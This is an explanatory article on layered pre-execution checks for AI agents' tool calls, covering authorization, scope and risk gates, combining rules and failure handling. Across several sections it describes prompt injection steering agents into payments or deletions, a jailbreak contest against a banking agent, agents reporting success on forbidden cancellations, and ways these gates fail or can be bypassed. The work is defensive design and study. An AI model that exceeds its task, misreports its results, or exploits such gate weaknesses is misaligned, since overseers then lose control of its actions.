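# Multi-gate registries: several independent checks before an AI agent's action runs

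## What gates, verdicts and registries are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and acts through tools, which are functions that send an email, change a file or pay a refund. Organisations often put several checks between the model's choice and its effect, hoping that one check will stop what another lets through. A multi-gate registry is a list of separate checks, called gates, and a rule that combines their verdicts into one decision. Each gate must give its verdict on a proposed action before the action runs.

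### How software intercepts a tool call

A language model produces text, so it cannot pay a refund itself. It can request one with a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a function to run and gives its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the cycle. The developer's application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. The model replies with a final answer or with one or more tool calls. For each call, the application extracts the arguments, runs the function and sends back the result, and the model continues from there.

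After the model replies and before the function runs, the action is only a request, which other software can still read, hold or discard. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a common way to do this with a blocking hook. The framework that runs the agent calls a checking function before every tool call, and the tool does not run until that function returns a decision. Because the hook is part of the framework, a request still has to pass the check even if someone has manipulated the model into making it. However, Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer's application usually learns of those calls only after they finish, too late for a check inside the application to stop them.

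Besides the hook, Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, lists three places where a check can run: a wrapper around each tool in the agent's own code, a proxy on the agent's network path, and a gateway in front of a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools. The placement determines what information the check receives. In the system that Shaw tested, the wrapper receives every argument but no network destination, while the proxy receives the destination and the body of the request but no definition of the tool. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, count at least six placements and find a recurring trade-off. A check close to the model has rich information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check close to the resource is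 hard to bypass but often has little information beyond the credential sent with the request.

### The parts, in one refund

Suppose a support agent is working on a ticket about order 4471. It proposes a $900 refund on order 4417, payable to a newly added card. The agent's account is allowed to refund up to $1,000.

The call goes through three gates, which are checks that run before a proposed tool call and return a verdict, such as allow, deny or escalate. The authorization check tests whether this agent, acting for this person, has the right to perform this kind of action. It returns allow because 900 dollars is under the limit. The scope check tests whether the action belongs to the task the agent was given. It returns deny because the ticket concerns a different order. The risk check assesses how much harm the action could do and whether anyone can undo it. Money sent to a new card is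 hard to get back, so it returns escalate, which means holding the action until a person decides.

The three gates disagree about the refund, though none has malfunctioned, so the system needs a way to reach one decision. A registry is the maintained list of gates that apply to a call, together with their order and a combining rule, which turns several verdicts into one decision. If the rule lets a single denial block the action, the refund is not paid. If it sends every disagreement to a person, a member of staff has to review the refund. If the registry held only the authorization check, the 900 dollars would be paid.

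Systems differ in the verdicts they offer. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function of the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, with two possible outputs, allow and reject. The decision service in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) has a third verdict, which requires a human's approval before the action runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this third verdict "review" and explains that some actions are lawful but consequential, so a plain yes or no is not enough for them. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, uses five verdicts, two of which let the action run in altered form. A gate may also abstain, which means it returns no opinion rather than allowing the action.

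Besanson reserves the word "gate" for deterministic checkpoints. A wider sense that includes checks by a language model fits practice better, because some products, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, let developers mix the two. According to Anthropic's guide, developers list checks, called hooks, in a settings file and specify which tools each one covers. In the guide's example, two hooks cover shell commands. One logs every command and reports no decision. The other denies any command that contains "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. When Claude proposes such a command, both hooks run in parallel, Claude Code merges the results, and the denial prevails. Anthropic does not call the settings file a registry, but the setup has the parts of one: a list of checks, the calls each check covers, and a rule for merging the results.

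### Two things called a registry

"Multi-gate registry" is a descriptive name, not a standard term. Reddy and colleagues write of a "gate suite". *Janus* (2026) describes a system that combines six types of gate, including a risk limit and a human, into one verdict, but it does not call the set a registry. The nearest match in published code is probably GATE_REGISTRY, a table that links short names to checking functions in the open-source project documented in Open Data Hub's *Gates*. That project's gates filter the input before an agent's whole run and inspect the output afterward, but they do not check each tool call before it takes effect.

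Cloud providers use "registry" in a different sense, to mean a catalogue. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, describes its Agent Registry as a governed catalogue where an organisation's teams can find agents, tools and MCP servers. Microsoft's agent registry is an inventory of all the agents operating in an organisation, whoever made them. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* most clearly distinguishes the registry from the policies and their enforcement. The Agent Registry is the directory of approved agents, tools and destinations, separate policies determine which actions an agent may take, and a gateway enforces those policies on network traffic.

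A registry of gates records which checks a particular call has to pass, whereas a catalogue records which tools an organisation has vetted. Checking that a tool is in the catalogue can be one of the gates, as AWS recommends in *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*. AWS also warns there that a list has no effect until something enforces it. Any agent that can reach AWS's gateway can use a tool as soon as it is added, unless the organisation adds policies to restrict access. A catalogue doesn't help with the refund on order 4417, because the refund tool is approved and the agent is calling it in the approved format.

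### The older design: one part decides, another enforces

The idea of holding a request while a separate component decides on it is much older than language models. A well-known statement of it is OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)* (2002), a specification from an industry standards body that defines a common language for writing access policies. It addressed a problem in large companies, where the IT, personnel, legal and finance departments each managed part of the security policy, while the mail system, the remote-access system and others enforced it. Administrators configured each system separately, which made changing the policy expensive and unreliable. It was also nearly impossible to get an overall view of which safeguards were in force.

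XACML's remedy was to separate two jobs. A policy decision point evaluates the policies that apply to a request and returns a decision. A policy enforcement point stands in front of the resource, asks for that decision and carries it out. A request then travels as follows:

1. Policy writers make their policies available to the decision point in advance.
2. Someone requests access, and the request arrives at the enforcement point.
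3. An intermediary translates the request into a common format and gathers facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances.
4. The decision point finds the policies that apply, evaluates them and returns its decision.
5. The enforcement point lets the request through or refuses it.

The specification already allowed several policies to apply to one request, with standard "combining algorithms" to merge their results. Besides permit and deny, a result could be "not applicable" or "indeterminate". The arrangement works only if no request can bypass the enforcement point. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, which means that the system must check every access.

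The design carries over to agents with little change. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) gives a version for tool calls in sixteen lines of pseudocode. The enforcement point intercepts the call, gets a decision and logs it. If the decision is to deny the call, the caller gets an error. If the decision requires approval, the software requests it and returns an error if it is refused. Otherwise the enforcement point makes any changes to the arguments that the decision requires, runs the tool and logs the outcome. In these terms, the gates and the combining rule are part of the decision point, and the hook, wrapper or proxy is the enforcement point.

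An instruction to the model is therefore not a gate. A company might write "only refund the order named in the ticket" into the text that the agent receives at the start of each session, and the agent might nearly always comply. Surapani and colleagues grant that training and instructions make models propose unauthorized actions less often, which they consider a useful first filter. They object to relying on it alone because compliance is only probabilistic and leaves no auditable record of a decision. AWS, in *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, adds that an attacker can manipulate a prompt, and recommends a check outside the model that runs regardless of how the agent arrived at the call.

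### What agents change

XACML was designed for requesters that are more predictable than AI agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that in conventional software, programmers fix in code which component calls which, and keep that logic separate from untrusted data. An agent works out its sequence of calls while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside material. There may be several routes to the user's goal that touch different records and have different effects, so permission for one route need not cover another. Policy writers cannot list the calls in advance because the agent has not yet chosen them.

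Outside material can also steer the agent. A web page or document may contain a hidden instruction, which a model may treat as a command. This attack is called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues trace an example through a company's systems. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without saying that the user authorized only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It has correctly identified the caller but cannot tell that a stranger's email triggered the call. Computer scientists have long called this pattern the confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its legitimate privileges on someone else's behalf.

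An agent can do the same damage with no attacker present. Reddy and colleagues study airline customer-service agents whose tools run any well-formed request. The cancellation tool may confirm that a reservation exists and then cancel it, even when the fare rules forbid cancellation. The tool reports no error, and the agent may then report success. In the refund example, 4417 could be 4471 with two digits swapped by mistake, or it could come from a line that a fraudster planted in the ticket. The payment service receives the same call in both cases, and apart from the order number and the card, the call looks like any proper 900-dollar refund.

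The classical enforcement point stood between a user and a resource. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts enforcement on the action itself, so an agent allowed to read a customer's records can still be stopped from making a payment.

### Rule gates and model judges

Gates reach their verdicts in two ways. A rule gate applies written conditions and gives the same verdict on the same input. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example for a refund tool, written in the policy language Cedar. The rule is meant to let only the user John process refunds, and only of 500 dollars or less. Cedar denies any action that no policy permits. Such a gate takes little computation and is easy to audit, but it enforces what someone wrote, which may not be what they meant. The condition in AWS's example reads "less than 500", so John cannot refund exactly 500 dollars. It also doesn't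 mention the order, so John could refund 400 dollars on the wrong one. A model judge is a gate in which a language model reads the proposed action and gives the verdict. Claude Code also offers this: the developer writes the test in plain language, the software sends it to a Claude model with the details of the call, and the model returns a yes or a no. A judge can handle matters that are hard to reduce to conditions. If the customer had written "and the same for my other order" in the ticket about 4471, a rule that compares order numbers would still deny the refund on 4417, while a judge could work out that the customer had asked for it. But a judge is one more stochastic model call, as Reddy and colleagues point out, so its verdict on the same input can vary. A judge also works by reading text, so the planted line that misled the agent may mislead the judge as well.

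## Authorization, scope and risk as three separate questions

The refund on order 4417 got three different results because each gate used different information: the agent's refund limit, the ticket, and how hard it would be to recover money from a new card. None of these can replace another, and different people usually supply them.

### What each check needs to know

An authorization check needs the identities of the agent and the person it acts for, and a list of rights and any limits on them. Administrators or the owner of the resource write that list before they know what anyone will ask the agent to do, so the check has no information about purpose. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "files.read", a permission in OAuth 2.0, the standard online services use to let a program act for a user. The permission doesn't record why the agent is reading, which documents the task concerns,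 who may receive them or when the task ends.

A scope check works mainly from the user's request, but requests often leave out details that the agent has to fill in from what it reads. *MobileGrail* (2026), a safety design for agents that operate phones, allows text found during a task to supply a missing detail but not to authorize an additional operation. An agent creating a calendar event may take the address from a booking confirmation, but it may not follow an instruction in that confirmation to forward the itinerary to an outside recipient. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that consent to a kind of action does not cover every possible target. When the user asks the agent to pick something from a list, the paper's policy takes the criterion from the request, works out the right item itself, and requires the agent's choice to match.

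A scope check cannot determine whether a request was a good idea. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Sapien* that if a user asks to delete the wrong file, the deletion falls within the task and their system has no reason to deny it.

A risk check needs facts about the tool's effects, usually from the tool's author. It also needs the current state of the records and a statement of how much risk the organisation accepts. Tiffany and colleagues argue that irreversibility and risk tolerance cannot be inferred from the request alone, and they suggest adding a separate confirmation step after their own check. A risk check does not show who wanted the action; for example, a refund to a new card is just as hard to reverse whether the customer or a fraudster asked for it.

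The verdicts can therefore come apart in every direction:

| Situation | Authorization | Scope | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a summary of today's calendar. The agent, which may read all the user's files, opens an old tax return. | allow | deny | allow: reading changes nothing |
| A customer asks for a typo in a delivery address to be fixed. The agent has read-only access to orders. | deny | allow | allow: anyone can change it back |
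| An engineer asks for an old code repository to be deleted. The agent has the right to delete it. | allow | allow | escalate: nobody can restore it |

The calendar case can happen without an attacker. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, though neither the agent nor the person instructing it had any ill intent. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) explains that even a cooperative agent can go beyond its assignment because its credential allows it to.

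In the address case, the customer's request does not give the agent a right it lacks. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* makes this a fixed rule. A policy for a particular agent may narrow the resource owner's limits but never widen them. A person's approval can release a held call but cannot reverse the owner's denial. Other systems use their combining rules to settle such disagreements instead.

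Sources use these terms differently. In OAuth, a "scope" is a standing permission, so it belongs to the authorization check. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses "authorization" for what the current task permits and "access control" for standing limits. Its example still shows the difference between the two checks. A company may cap an agent's spending at $500 per transaction, but if the user says to pay $100, the agent may not pay $499.

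### Standing rights: the agent passport

*Before the Tool Call* describes the Open Agent Passport, a design that is almost purely an authorization check. Each agent has a passport, a signed file that lists its capabilities, such as making charges, and its limits, such as $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per day. The passport also includes an assurance level, which records how thoroughly someone has verified the identity behind the agent. The levels range from the agent's own word to official identity and financial documents. Separate "policy packs" contain the rules for each type of action. The refund pack requires every call to include an amount, a currency and a reason code, and lists the conditions for denial.

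When the agent proposes a call, the software works through these steps and denies the call as soon as one of them fails:

1. It checks that the passport is active.
2. It checks that the passport lists the capability.
3. It looks up the policy pack for that capability, and denies the call if there is none.
4. It compares the passport's assurance level with the minimum in the pack.
5. It tests the call against each rule in the pack.
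6. If the passport requires approval, it escalates. Otherwise it allows the call.

Every test compares numbers or looks up a value in a list, which makes this a rule gate. The cloud version returns a verdict in a median of 53 milliseconds. The specification includes an escalation step, but the reference software doesn't implement it yet. No step checks the action against the task, so the $900 refund on the wrong order would pass as long as its reason code was on the list.

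Uchi Uchibeke, who wrote the paper and founded the company that develops the software, tested the design in a public contest with a $5,000 prize. Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. At the easiest level, the policy allowed any merchant and set high limits. The model declined to propose a transfer in 202 of 788 attempts. The other 586 reached the gate, which allowed 581 and denied five. The attackers won 588 times, or 74.6%, counting seven wins from before the gate was fully in place. At the hardest level, none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

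That contrast is less informative than it looks, because it compares a policy that allowed nearly everything with one that apparently allowed nothing. *Before the Tool Call* describes the policy at the hardest level as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit", which means step 2 denies every transfer, including an honest customer's. (A later passage says that the policy permits transfers to listed recipients within limits, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier description.) The contest does show that persuading the model was not enough, since in several sessions participants convinced it that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, and the gate still denied the transfer. To judge the gate, a bank would need the attackers' success rate under a policy that lets ordinary customers make payments, along with the share of those payments that the gate blocks.

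Signing a credential prevents forgery but does not narrow what the credential permits. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) separates these two effects by replaying recorded requests from five open models against four versions of an authorization layer. Three versions limited the credential to the task and its resources, and all three had zero harmful executions. Adding proof of who sent the request, or moving the decision to an outside policy engine, did not change that count. In this experiment, the protection came from the limits written into the credential.

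### KAIJU's four variables

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, divide the decision more finely. KAIJU is a system for running agents in which a language model plans a set of tool calls and separate software carries them out. Before each call, a gate in compiled code evaluates four variables:

- **Scope** is the list of tools the agent may call, with an optional ceiling on how consequential each tool's calls may be. The organisation's policy sets it.
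- **Intent** is a ceiling for the current task. Whatever starts the task sets it: 0 for a routine scheduled job, 1 for a human operator and 2 for an explicit override.
- **Impact** is how consequential the proposed call is: 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. The tool's author supplies it, and it can depend on the arguments.
- **Clearance** is a yes or no from an outside service, which receives the tool's name, the arguments and the user's identity.

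The call runs only if all three of these conditions hold:

*t* ∈ *S*

*I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(*σ*, *c*)

*C*(*t*, *p*, *u*) = allow

Here *t* is the tool, *p* its arguments and *u* the user. *S* is the list of permitted tools, *I* the impact, *σ* the intent ceiling, *c* the scope's ceiling for that tool, and *C* the clearance service. In the paper's example, a user working at intent 1 asks for the file test.txt to be deleted. Deletion has an impact of 2, which exceeds 1, so the gate blocks the call. A check of whether the call matched the task would have allowed it, because the user had asked for the deletion.

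An agent can have several scopes at once, and KAIJU merges them by taking the union of their tools and the lowest ceiling for each tool. Suppose one scope allows the command line up to impact 2, plus email, while another allows the command line up to impact 1, plus a database. The merged scope allows email, the database, and the command line up to impact 1. An administrator who adds the second scope to restrict the command line therefore also gives the agent the database. The narrowing rule in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* prevents this.

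KAIJU's scope and clearance are authorization checks, scope for the tool and clearance for the individual resource. Impact is a risk label, and intent is a limit on acceptable risk. Despite their names, neither "scope" nor "intent" compares the call with the user's request. In the refund case, the tool would be on the list, a payment would presumably count as a write, and a human operator's limit would permit it. Only the clearance service could stop the refund to the wrong order, and only if someone had built it to look up the ticket.

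Guerin and Guerin write that "no single entity, including the LLM, controls more than one" of the four variables, and conclude that compromising one does not compromise the gate. Their evaluation measures speed and completion on 40 queries, and accuracy on 127 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants. One mode of KAIJU answered 15.7% of the GAIA questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for a conventional agent. The evaluation doesn't test their conclusion about the gate, because it didn't include attacks or falsified variables, or count the harmful calls the gate stopped. They also acknowledge that the safety properties are not formally verified.

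The claim therefore rests on the design, which only partly supports it. The model cannot raise the intent ceiling or add a tool to the list, which is better than asking a model to approve its own actions. But the variables depend on one another. The gate compares the same impact number with both ceilings, so a tool author who labels a deletion as 0 defeats both at once. The same weakness appears when several gates share a label. The model also has some influence over the impact number, because it writes the arguments. For command-line tools, KAIJU works out the impact by matching patterns in the command, but a destructive command can often be written in several ways, and the patterns may miss some of them. Finally, the separation is between roles, and in a small company one engineer may write the policy, the tools and the clearance service.

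Another of KAIJU's precautions, hiding the reason for a denial, may partly backfire. The gate does this so that an attacker cannot use the model to find the policy's boundary by trial and error. But the model then cannot tell a blocked call from any other failure, and KAIJU responds to failures by planning replacements, including calls to other tools. A denial could therefore start a search for another way to do the same thing. Every replacement also passes through the gate, so the danger is limited to routes that the gate would miss.

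### Comparing the call with the request

Google's semantic governance policies compare the call with what the user asked for. They were in preview in November 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*. A gateway between the agent and its model enforces the policies. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* explains that when the model's reply contains a tool call, the gateway intercepts the reply and sends the call, the chat history and the company's rules for that agent to a policy engine, where another language model judges the call. If the call is denied, the engine replaces it with a denial message, so the agent never receives the call.

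The judge applies two tests, and the call must pass both. The first compares the call with the user's request. If a user asks for a calendar summary and the model proposes sending an email, the judge should deny it. The second compares the call with rules the company has written in plain English. In Google Cloud's example, a rule forbids automated refunds above $75, so the judge would deny a refund on an $89 order even though the customer had asked for it. A rule like this is a standing limit, so the product handles part of the authorization question as well as scope. A company can switch off the first test and keep only its rules.

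Pogorelec recounts Google's example of a finance team's agent, which may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. It can email them to the company's controller, but emailing them to an outside investor breaks the rule. In another case, the agent reads a planning document containing hidden text that tells it to delete a folder of drafts, and the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. A fixed list of tools would not have caught this, since deleting drafts is one of the agent's normal functions.

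The judge's weakness is that it relies mainly on the conversation. Google Cloud's *Best practices* describes a marketing agent with a rule against starting campaigns without a manager's explicit approval. When the user tells the agent to go ahead, the judge finds no approval in the history and denies the call. The user then writes that a vice president has reviewed the brief and approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows it. Google presents this as the system working correctly, but the judge's only evidence of the approval is the user's message, which a user could also write without the vice president's approval. An authorization check could look for the approval in a system that the user can't edit.

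Deepti Sehrawat, the Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes, recommends using the policies alongside other controls, since a language model's verdicts may vary. She also advises putting any facts that a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings release, into the agent's instructions. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry-run mode that logs verdicts without blocking anything, so a company can find badly worded rules before they stop real work. Google's guides give worked examples of the judge's verdicts but no measured error rates, so it is still unclear how often the judge misses a call it should block or blocks a legitimate one.

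### Fixing the limits before the agent reads anything

Text that a stranger plants in the chat history can mislead the judge as well as the agent. Several research systems avoid this by working out the task's limits at the start, when the user's request is the only text to interpret.

In Sapien, a language model reads only the request and the tool documentation, then writes a policy that specifies which sequences of calls the task permits. Other software enforces the policy on every call. Tiffany and colleagues give the example "refund the person who sent me money last week". A simple list of permitted tools would have to include the one for sending money, and would then allow any amount to any account. The policy can't name the recipient in advance, because nobody has looked up who that is yet. Sapien's policy instead requires the agent to list the transactions first. It then allows a payment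 only to a sender, and of an amount, that appears among the past week's transactions, and nothing in those transactions can change this rule.

Some requests depend partly on another text, as in "complete the items on my to-do list". For these, Sapien leaves part of the policy blank and fills it in once the agent has fetched the list. This is more flexible, but it presumably gives anyone who can edit the list some influence over what the agent may do.

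Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker completely controls the agent and working out whether each policy would still permit the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools did. The agents' success rates stayed within a few percentage points of those of agents with no policy.

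Sharma and colleagues move the check to the services that receive the calls. Each service gets the user's task and works out for itself which call to expect. If the task is to pay a quarter of a Citibank balance from a Chase account, Chase expects a payment to Citibank of a quarter of that balance. Citibank signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts $100 and refuses $101 unless the user explicitly approves it. In tests, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls in which the researchers had changed an argument, swapped a tool or skipped a condition.

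Early limits did less well in *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces them in the operating system. For each task, a model used only the description to write a policy that named files, commands and sensitive targets such as credentials. Of 106 tasks in which an unprotected agent did something unsafe, the policies prevented the unsafe behavior in 78. The system is not mainly designed to prevent some harms, such as unsafe content that the agent writes into a file.

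The benchmarks differ too much for a ranking, but differences in the tasks help explain the gap. Sharma and colleagues assume an unambiguous task, such as paying "a quarter of my balance", which determines the payment to the cent. Many real requests are closer to "triage these tickets", an example from Surapani and colleagues. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces a wide policy, which may permit harmful calls. How tightly the limits can be set in advance therefore depends on how much the user has said.

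Authorization also depends on whose words count as the request. If an employee tells the refund agent to settle the ticket for order 4471, a policy written then can restrict refunds to that order. If the ticket itself counts as part of the request, a fraudster who plants a line in it will influence the policy.

### Whether anyone can undo it

Risk checks are often much simpler than this. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature for coding agents, sorts tools into those that read, write and delete. By default, read tools run without approval, while write and delete tools need a person's approval. An administrator can make a tool's setting stricter for a single project than for its group, but not looser. The labels are easy to understand, but they describe the tool rather than the specific action, so correcting a typo and overwriting a whole file both count as writes.

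*RATION* (2026) bases the risk limit on the type of task. A language model identifies the type and selects a risk policy derived from past tasks of that type. A deterministic monitor then adds up the risk as the agent makes its calls.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, concentrate on reversibility. Before a call changes anything, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it, and refuses the call if it finds no adequate one. An expert first describes by hand how each tool's effects can be reversed. Each undo step then gets a score between 0 and 1, according to five categories:

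- If another tool exactly reverses the change, the score is *w*, the expert's confidence in that description.
- If the change is reversible only under some condition, the score is *w* when the condition currently holds and 0 when it doesn't.
- If another tool can make up for the change at some cost, such as a cancellation fee, the score is *w* × (1 − loss).
- If the action uses up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use certificate, the score is 0.
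- If the action has an effect outside the system, such as an email, the score is 0.

A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the tested version refuses any sequence that scores below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.9, a loss of 0.05 gives a score of 0.855, which passes, while a loss of 0.15 gives 0.765, which fails. POLAR never runs or simulates the undo steps, so a passing score means that a way to undo the sequence has been described but not tested.

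The researchers tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They ran six models 150 times in each setting and left out runs that ended in errors. The table gives the mean task reward, from 0 to 1, without any gate and with POLAR.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
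| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

POLAR improved the reward in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it helped the four weaker models and hurt the two stronger ones, and it cut GPT-OSS-120B's retail reward by more than half. The researchers also adapted two rival safeguards: a language model that judges whether a call is reversible and a registry of compensating actions. Using no gate gave the best reward in eight combinations, POLAR in five, the judge in four and the registry in one. All six models are well behind the best available in late 2026, and the pattern gives little reason to expect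 a stronger agent to gain.

Even the airline gains may owe little to the search for a way to undo each change. Kang and colleagues ran a version on Qwen3-8B that recognised only exact inverses. No airline tool has one, so this version refused nearly every change. It raised the reward by 0.087, against 0.080 for the full system in the same tests, a difference well within the margin of error. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes may do better when something stops it from making any.

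Reward is also an awkward measure for a safety gate, as the researchers say, because it doesn't measure harm prevented. Nobody labelled whether the 1,745 calls POLAR blocked were harmful. In retail, most of the blocked calls were returns, exchanges and cancellations. POLAR scored these as irreversible, but they are often what the customer contacted the shop to get, so escalating them makes more sense than refusing them. POLAR has a setting that asks the customer to confirm instead, but its archived results conflict with the figures originally submitted, and the researchers withheld the comparison.

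## Silence, errors and timeouts

The scope check relied on the ticket to deny the refund on order 4417. If the ticket system is down, the check has no order number to compare, but the software must still pay the refund or withhold it. Which it does depends on how the registry treats a gate that returns no usable verdict.

### Four outcomes that look alike

A gate that hasn't denied a call may have allowed it, abstained, failed to reach a decision or crashed. These are easy to confuse, because in none of them does the gate object. For the scope check on refunds, they could arise like this:

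| What happens | Outcome | XACML result |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket names the order in the call. | allow | permit |
| The call looks up a delivery date, and the check covers only refunds. | abstain | not applicable |
| The ticket system returns an error. | unable to decide | indeterminate |
| The check's own process dies. | crash | none |

OASIS's draft *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) restates XACML's model without tying it to the XML format. It defines how a single rule produces these results. A rule has a condition and an effect, either permit or deny. The rule returns its effect if the condition is true and "not applicable" if the condition is false. For example, a rule that denies refunds above $1,000 returns "not applicable" for a $900 refund, which doesn't approve the refund. If the software cannot work out whether the condition is true, the rule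 returns "indeterminate", which OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines as the result of an invalid expression or an operational error.

A broken deny rule is more worrying than a broken permit rule, so ACAL labels the error with the result the rule could have given. "Indeterminate{D}" means the result could have been a denial but not a permission, "Indeterminate{P}" means it could have been a permission but not a denial, and "Indeterminate{DP}" means it could have been either. A combining rule can use these labels, but the enforcement point receives only a plain "indeterminate".

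The decision point has to return "indeterminate" when it cannot decide, but if it crashes, it returns nothing. The enforcement point therefore needs its own rule for a missing reply.

Missing information can count as either an abstention or an error. In XACML 3.0, the MustBePresent setting determines which. When it is off, as it is by default, a missing attribute gives an empty set of values. A test that looks for a match in an empty set is false, so the rule that depends on it doesn't apply. If the policy writer turns the setting on, a missing attribute produces "indeterminate" instead. The decision point may then list the attributes it lacks, and the enforcement point may resend the request with those values added.

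### The case for failing closed, and for failing open

A gate that breaks or times out fails closed if the action is blocked and fails open if the action runs. XACML 3.0 applies the same distinction to enforcement points. A "deny-biased" enforcement point lets a request through only on a permit, while a "permit-biased" one refuses only on a denial. OASIS doesn't define how a "base" enforcement point should handle "not applicable" and "indeterminate" results, so two products can both follow the standard and treat the same outage in opposite ways.

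A denial may come with a duty, such as alerting the security team. In the permit-biased version, the enforcement point then denies access only if it can carry out that duty. Read literally, this rule means that a fault in the alerting system could turn a denial into access.

The basic argument for failing closed is that nobody knows whether a call is safe during an outage. Failing closed also guards against sabotage, because if errors let calls through, an attacker can break a gate instead of fooling it. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, warns that systems which allow actions on error "create exploitable failure modes". It also warns about search patterns that software can take extremely long to match. If a gate used such a pattern on the note attached to a refund, a fraudster could write a note that made the gate time out.

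Failing open keeps the agent working. *claude-cli-sdk 0.5.1*, a Rust library, gives each hook 30 seconds by default. If the hook takes longer, the library logs a warning and allows the call, so that a faulty hook cannot block a session permanently. A registry that fails closed blocks more legitimate calls as it adds gates. If each of three gates is down 1% of the time, and their outages are unrelated, the registry blocks about 3% of legitimate calls for that reason alone. With ten such gates, it blocks nearly 10%. An attacker who can break a gate that fails closed can also stop all the work that passes through it.

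The harm from failing open or failing closed differs from tool to tool. Blocking a refund may delay a customer's money by a day, but money sent to a fraudster's card may never be recovered. Blocking a search of the company's public help pages protects very little. So it makes sense to fail closed on actions that are hard to undo and to consider failing open on harmless ones. XACML 3.0 also lets an enforcement point respond to an error by consulting another decision point, or by reformulating the request and trying again, instead of refusing immediately.

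Treating an abstention as permission is a separate choice, and it can go wrong even when every component is working. OASIS notes that many web servers treat abstentions this way. A rule that protects a web address may then fail to match the same address written with percent codes or a detour through "/../", which would let the request through. OASIS recommends a policy that denies whatever no other policy covers.

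Hooks for agents have the same problem. Anthropic gives an example of a hook that denies changes to any file whose path ends in "/.env". These files often hold passwords. Windows paths use backslashes, as in "C:\project\.env", so the pattern doesn't match and the hook doesn't block the change.

### Microsoft's draft: one outage, two results

The draft of 16 May 2026 specifies the engine that decides on tool calls in Agent OS, part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. A company writes rules in policy files and can also connect outside policy engines, such as Open Policy Agent (OPA). For each call, Microsoft's engine works as follows:

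1. It sorts the rules by priority, and the first rule whose condition matches decides.
2. If no rule matches, it consults the outside engines in the order in which the company registered them. The first to return a result without an error decides.
3. If that produces no decision, it applies the default action. Section 3.2 sets this to allow unless the policy file changes it.

Section 16.1 seems to guarantee that an outage blocks the call. The engine must deny the action after any unhandled exception, and must not allow an action when it cannot determine whether the action is permitted. The cases covered include errors in communicating with outside engines.

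Section 14.3, by contrast, requires Microsoft's engine to skip any outside engine that returns a result containing an error and try the next one. If all the outside engines return errors, Microsoft's engine must use the default action.

Suppose a company's policy file has a single rule, which forbids deleting customer records, and leaves the default at allow. The refund rules are in OPA, which would deny the refund on order 4417. OPA is unreachable when the agent proposes the refund. No rule in the file matches, so Microsoft's engine calls the connector that links it to OPA, and the connection fails. The result depends on how someone programmed the connector:

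| | Connector catches the error | Connector lets the exception through |
|---|---|---|
| What Microsoft's engine receives | a result with "connection refused" in its error field | an unhandled exception |
| Section that applies | 14.3 | 16.1 |
| What the engine does | skips OPA, finds no other engine, applies the default | denies the call |
| Record required | an ordinary audit entry | an audit entry marked as an error, and an error-level log |
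| Effect | the company pays $900 | no payment |

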